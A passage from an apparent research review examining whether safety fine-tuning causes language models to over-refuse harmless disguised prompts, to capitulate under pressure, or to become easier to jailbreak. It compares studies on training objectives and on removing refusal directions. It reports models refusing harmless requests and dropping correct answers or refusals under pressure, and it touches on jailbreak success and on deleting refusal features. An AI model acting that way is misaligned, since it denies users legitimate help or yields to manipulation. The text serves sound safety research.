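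This is the closest published experiment to the removal test, and it supports two views. The results on harmful requests match what the distribution-shift view predicts. Plain safety data removed about 92% of the compliance with plain requests but only 18% of the compliance with disguised ones (reaches of 0.92 and 0.18 in that view's formula). No kind of safety data in the table made the model answer more harmful requests than the control did. A model trained on existing public safety data did answer more of the plain ones (66.0%), but a gap of 7 points on 159 requests could be chance.

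The results differ in the last column, where the control refused 2 of 250 harmless prompts in disguised form and the model trained on both kinds of harmful request refused 136. Extra training can't be the reason, since the model trained on plain harmful requests refused only 5. The safety data taught the model to treat an elaborate form as a reason to refuse, so it serves users worse than the control does on these prompts. Safety data hardly changed the refusal rate for prompts containing alarming words, which was already 8.4% in the control.

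For provoked refusal, a direct test supports the view that safety fine-tuning installs the weakness, but the test used an old model and narrow safety data that a careful developer would now avoid.

### A control for tuning itself

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, 2026) found a similar effect in newer models that had already had safety training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct further on about 1,200 disguised harmful prompts, paired with safe replies the model had written itself. As a control, they trained a second copy on the same number of plain harmless prompts. They trained a third copy on the harmful prompts alternating with harmless lookalikes. The table gives results in percent on prompts from one public collection.

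| Further training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts (control) | 4.7 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Disguised harmful prompts | 0.3 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Disguised harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes | 2.9 | 51.2 | 14.3 |

A simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the safety data, because training on only harmless prompts, as in the control, raised refusal of the lookalikes by 8 points. Safety training raised it by 60 points, so most of that rise comes from the safety data.

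Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, but the support for this depends on whether refusals are compared in percentage points or in odds. The gap in refusal rates between lookalikes and plain prompts is 48.4 percentage points after safety training and 23.7 in the control, an excess of 24.7. Relative to the control, safety training multiplied the odds of refusing a lookalike by about 10.3 and the odds of refusing a plain prompt by about 9.5. On the odds scale, then, the model became more inclined to refuse everything by about the same factor, and refusals of lookalikes rose by more percentage points because the model was already more inclined to refuse them.

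Neither scale is correct, so researchers should choose one before seeing the data and report results on both. The *WildTeaming at Scale* result holds on either scale, because refusals rose enormously on disguised prompts and barely at all on plain prompts with alarming words. The 300,000 ordinary examples in the training mix may have kept the refusals from spreading to plain prompts.

### More safety data

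If safety data causes over-refusal, more of it should cause more over-refusal, up to a point. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) tested released chat models with increasing amounts of safety preference data. In Llama 3.1 70B, which was also the safest model tested, refusal of harmless requests climbed steeply after 2,000 examples and passed 20% near 4,000. It stayed fairly stable in most of the other models over the same range.

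The content of the safety examples may matter more than their number. *Refuse without Refusal* varied the amount of safety data from 256 to 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on statements of refusal. This fits well with the view that safety fine-tuning installs the weakness, since the habit of refusing harmless prompts depends on what the examples contain.

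*WildTeaming at Scale* also varied the amount of safety data, using up to 60,000 safety examples alongside 150,000 general ones. Performance improved gradually as the amount increased, but the score averages success at refusing harmful requests with success at answering harmless ones, so a gain in one could mask a decline in the other. Testing whether more safety data installs a weakness requires separate scores for the two.

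The experiment also has to hold the total amount of training constant, for instance by replacing safety examples with neutral ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which removed examples that weaken safety from an open instruction mix, also tested removing examples at random. In one small model, random removal raised the success rate of an automated attack from 47.7% to 52.0%. Without this control, researchers might have attributed a change of this size to the choice of examples. Removing the suspect examples lowered attack success in all four models tested, so general data can also make a model easier to attack.

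### What added examples can and can't settle

*WildTeaming at Scale* cut refusals of disguised harmless prompts from 54.4% to 1.6% by adding such prompts to the training data. In Llama 3 8B, the harmless lookalikes undid only about half of the damage, perhaps because there were so few of them or because the model started with a stronger tendency to refuse.

A failure that disappears when coverage improves could have come from either distribution shift or an installed weakness. The examples added to improve coverage make the form familiar, but they also contradict the rule that the form is a reason to refuse. If the weakness was installed, contradicting that learned rule should weaken it too.

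For capitulation, a researcher could make the second turn of a conversation familiar to the model without teaching it how to handle objections. The added training data would be long conversations in which users ask follow-up questions, change the subject and thank the model, but never object to an answer. If capitulation then fell sharply, the cause was probably lack of practice with conversation. If it stayed the same, the distribution-shift view would need a less simple explanation. Examples in which the model keeps a correct answer might be a good remedy, but they could not separate the two explanations because they would also teach the model how to handle objections.

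### Changing the objective instead of the data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, approached the question from the other side, by varying how a model learns from data that they tried to hold fixed. They fine-tuned five released chat models on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. They updated a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone. The six training objectives were:

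- supervised fine-tuning (SFT);
- DPO;
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT objective;
- KL-regularised training, which penalises drift from the starting model;
- conditional training, which labels examples with a control token;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model ties such behaviour to the request.

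Vennemeyer and colleagues then tried five kinds of jailbreak. Up to 50,000 training tokens, the choice of objective made little difference to vulnerability. From 200,000, vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO and was lowest under ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of maths, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded at similar rates with ORPO (8.7%) and inoculation prompting (9.3%), but maths accuracy was lower with ORPO (60.0%, compared with 73.5%). The researchers conclude that the objective becomes a main influence on robustness as training grows.

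Their averages give weaker support. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all attacks and amounts of training.

| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
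| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

Outside maths, the objectives differ by less than two points, with margins of error nearly as large. On maths, SFT is second best and KL-regularised training is worst, the reverse of what the paper's summary suggests. Averages over all amounts of training could hide a late divergence, but the clearest evidence of one in the main text comes from a single attack.

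The data also differed somewhat between objectives. DPO and ORPO need rejected answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues supplied unsafe ones, which gave these two objectives safety information that plain SFT did not receive. Every model had already been through its developer's safety training, so the experiment measures how later training weakens that protection. It can't show whether safety data created a weakness, because it has no model trained without such data.

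The study bears on the alignment paradox, the claim that training that contrasts good behaviour with bad makes a model easier to exploit. DPO and ORPO both trained on such a contrast, but at large budgets one was among the most vulnerable and the other the least, so the contrast alone can't determine how vulnerable a model is. The study provides little evidence about capitulation, because its nearest measure, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions without a user who insists on them.

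### Other partial comparisons

Several other experiments include one part of the design. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents from the same starting models on helpfulness alone, safety alone, or both in either order. Safety gains largely survived later helpfulness training. The paper has the pair of models the removal test requires, a helpful-only model and its safety-tuned counterpart, but it scored them on safety and helpfulness, not on whether they keep a correct answer.

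*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) made the same comparison one step earlier, with reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness or on both. Those with harmlessness training did better on tests that penalise answers that seem helpful but mislead. We would expect the opposite if safety comparisons taught reward models to favour pleasing the user. The tests didn't isolate agreement with a false claim, so this is only indirect evidence about the reward gap.

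*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) trained models to be more sycophantic without changing their safety data. Refusal of harmful requests under pressure then fell by 7.8 points in a 2-billion-parameter model, 25.3 in a 9-billion one and 27.7 in a 35-billion one. This suggests that data teaching agreement can weaken refusals, a transfer between sycophancy and unsafe compliance that Irpan and colleagues didn't test for. Part of the fall may have another cause, because the pressured prompts included instructions to comply as well as social cues, and fine-tuning on harmless material can also erode refusals. Comparison with a copy trained on neutral data would make the result much stronger.

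Eshuijs and colleagues measured the gap between gameable users and others, which gives one row of the worked example. A second row would need the same measurement on the same models trained without their safety data.

No published study seems to have removed only the safety data from a training recipe and tested whether the model abandons correct answers under pressure. The experiment is affordable, since the Tülu team trained its 8-billion-parameter SFT model in six hours on 32 GPUs and has already trained the version without safety data.

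### Removing the suspected feature

Removing a feature from a finished model can show that a weakness depends on that feature, but not where the feature came from, because researchers might be able to remove it equally well whether the model inherited it or safety fine-tuning installed it. The test can reveal the feature's origin only if researchers run it on matched models and check whether the feature is weaker or missing in the control.

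Training data seems to shape the refusal feature. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in a small OLMo 2 model to training on the first token of refusals. Repetitive openings concentrated refusal in a few directions, and more varied openings could make refusal harder to remove. Two models with the same refusal behaviour might therefore respond differently to the same intervention only because the refusals in their training data were worded differently.

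Small models may lack the feature for capitulation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* examines eight models from two families and reports that a usable direction appears above a size threshold rather than gradually. Experiments on very small models could therefore miss it.

A benchmark of maths and general knowledge is also not enough to check that "ability stays". *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared two models with versions whose refusal direction had been deleted, using 21,600 weekly predictions about Polish shares. Deleting the direction changed the predictions, although they had nothing to do with refusing, and made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. Researchers should also check that the model still accepts valid corrections, because a model that stops giving in only because it ignores corrections has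 not passed the test.

Provoked refusals need a narrower target than the whole refusal feature, because removing that feature would stop a model from refusing anything, not just harmless role-play. Fine-tuning is more likely to have installed the link between a prompt's elaborate form and the refusal. In the *WildTeaming at Scale* models, that link should be strong after training on disguised harmful requests alone, and weak or absent in both the control and the model also trained on harmless counterparts.
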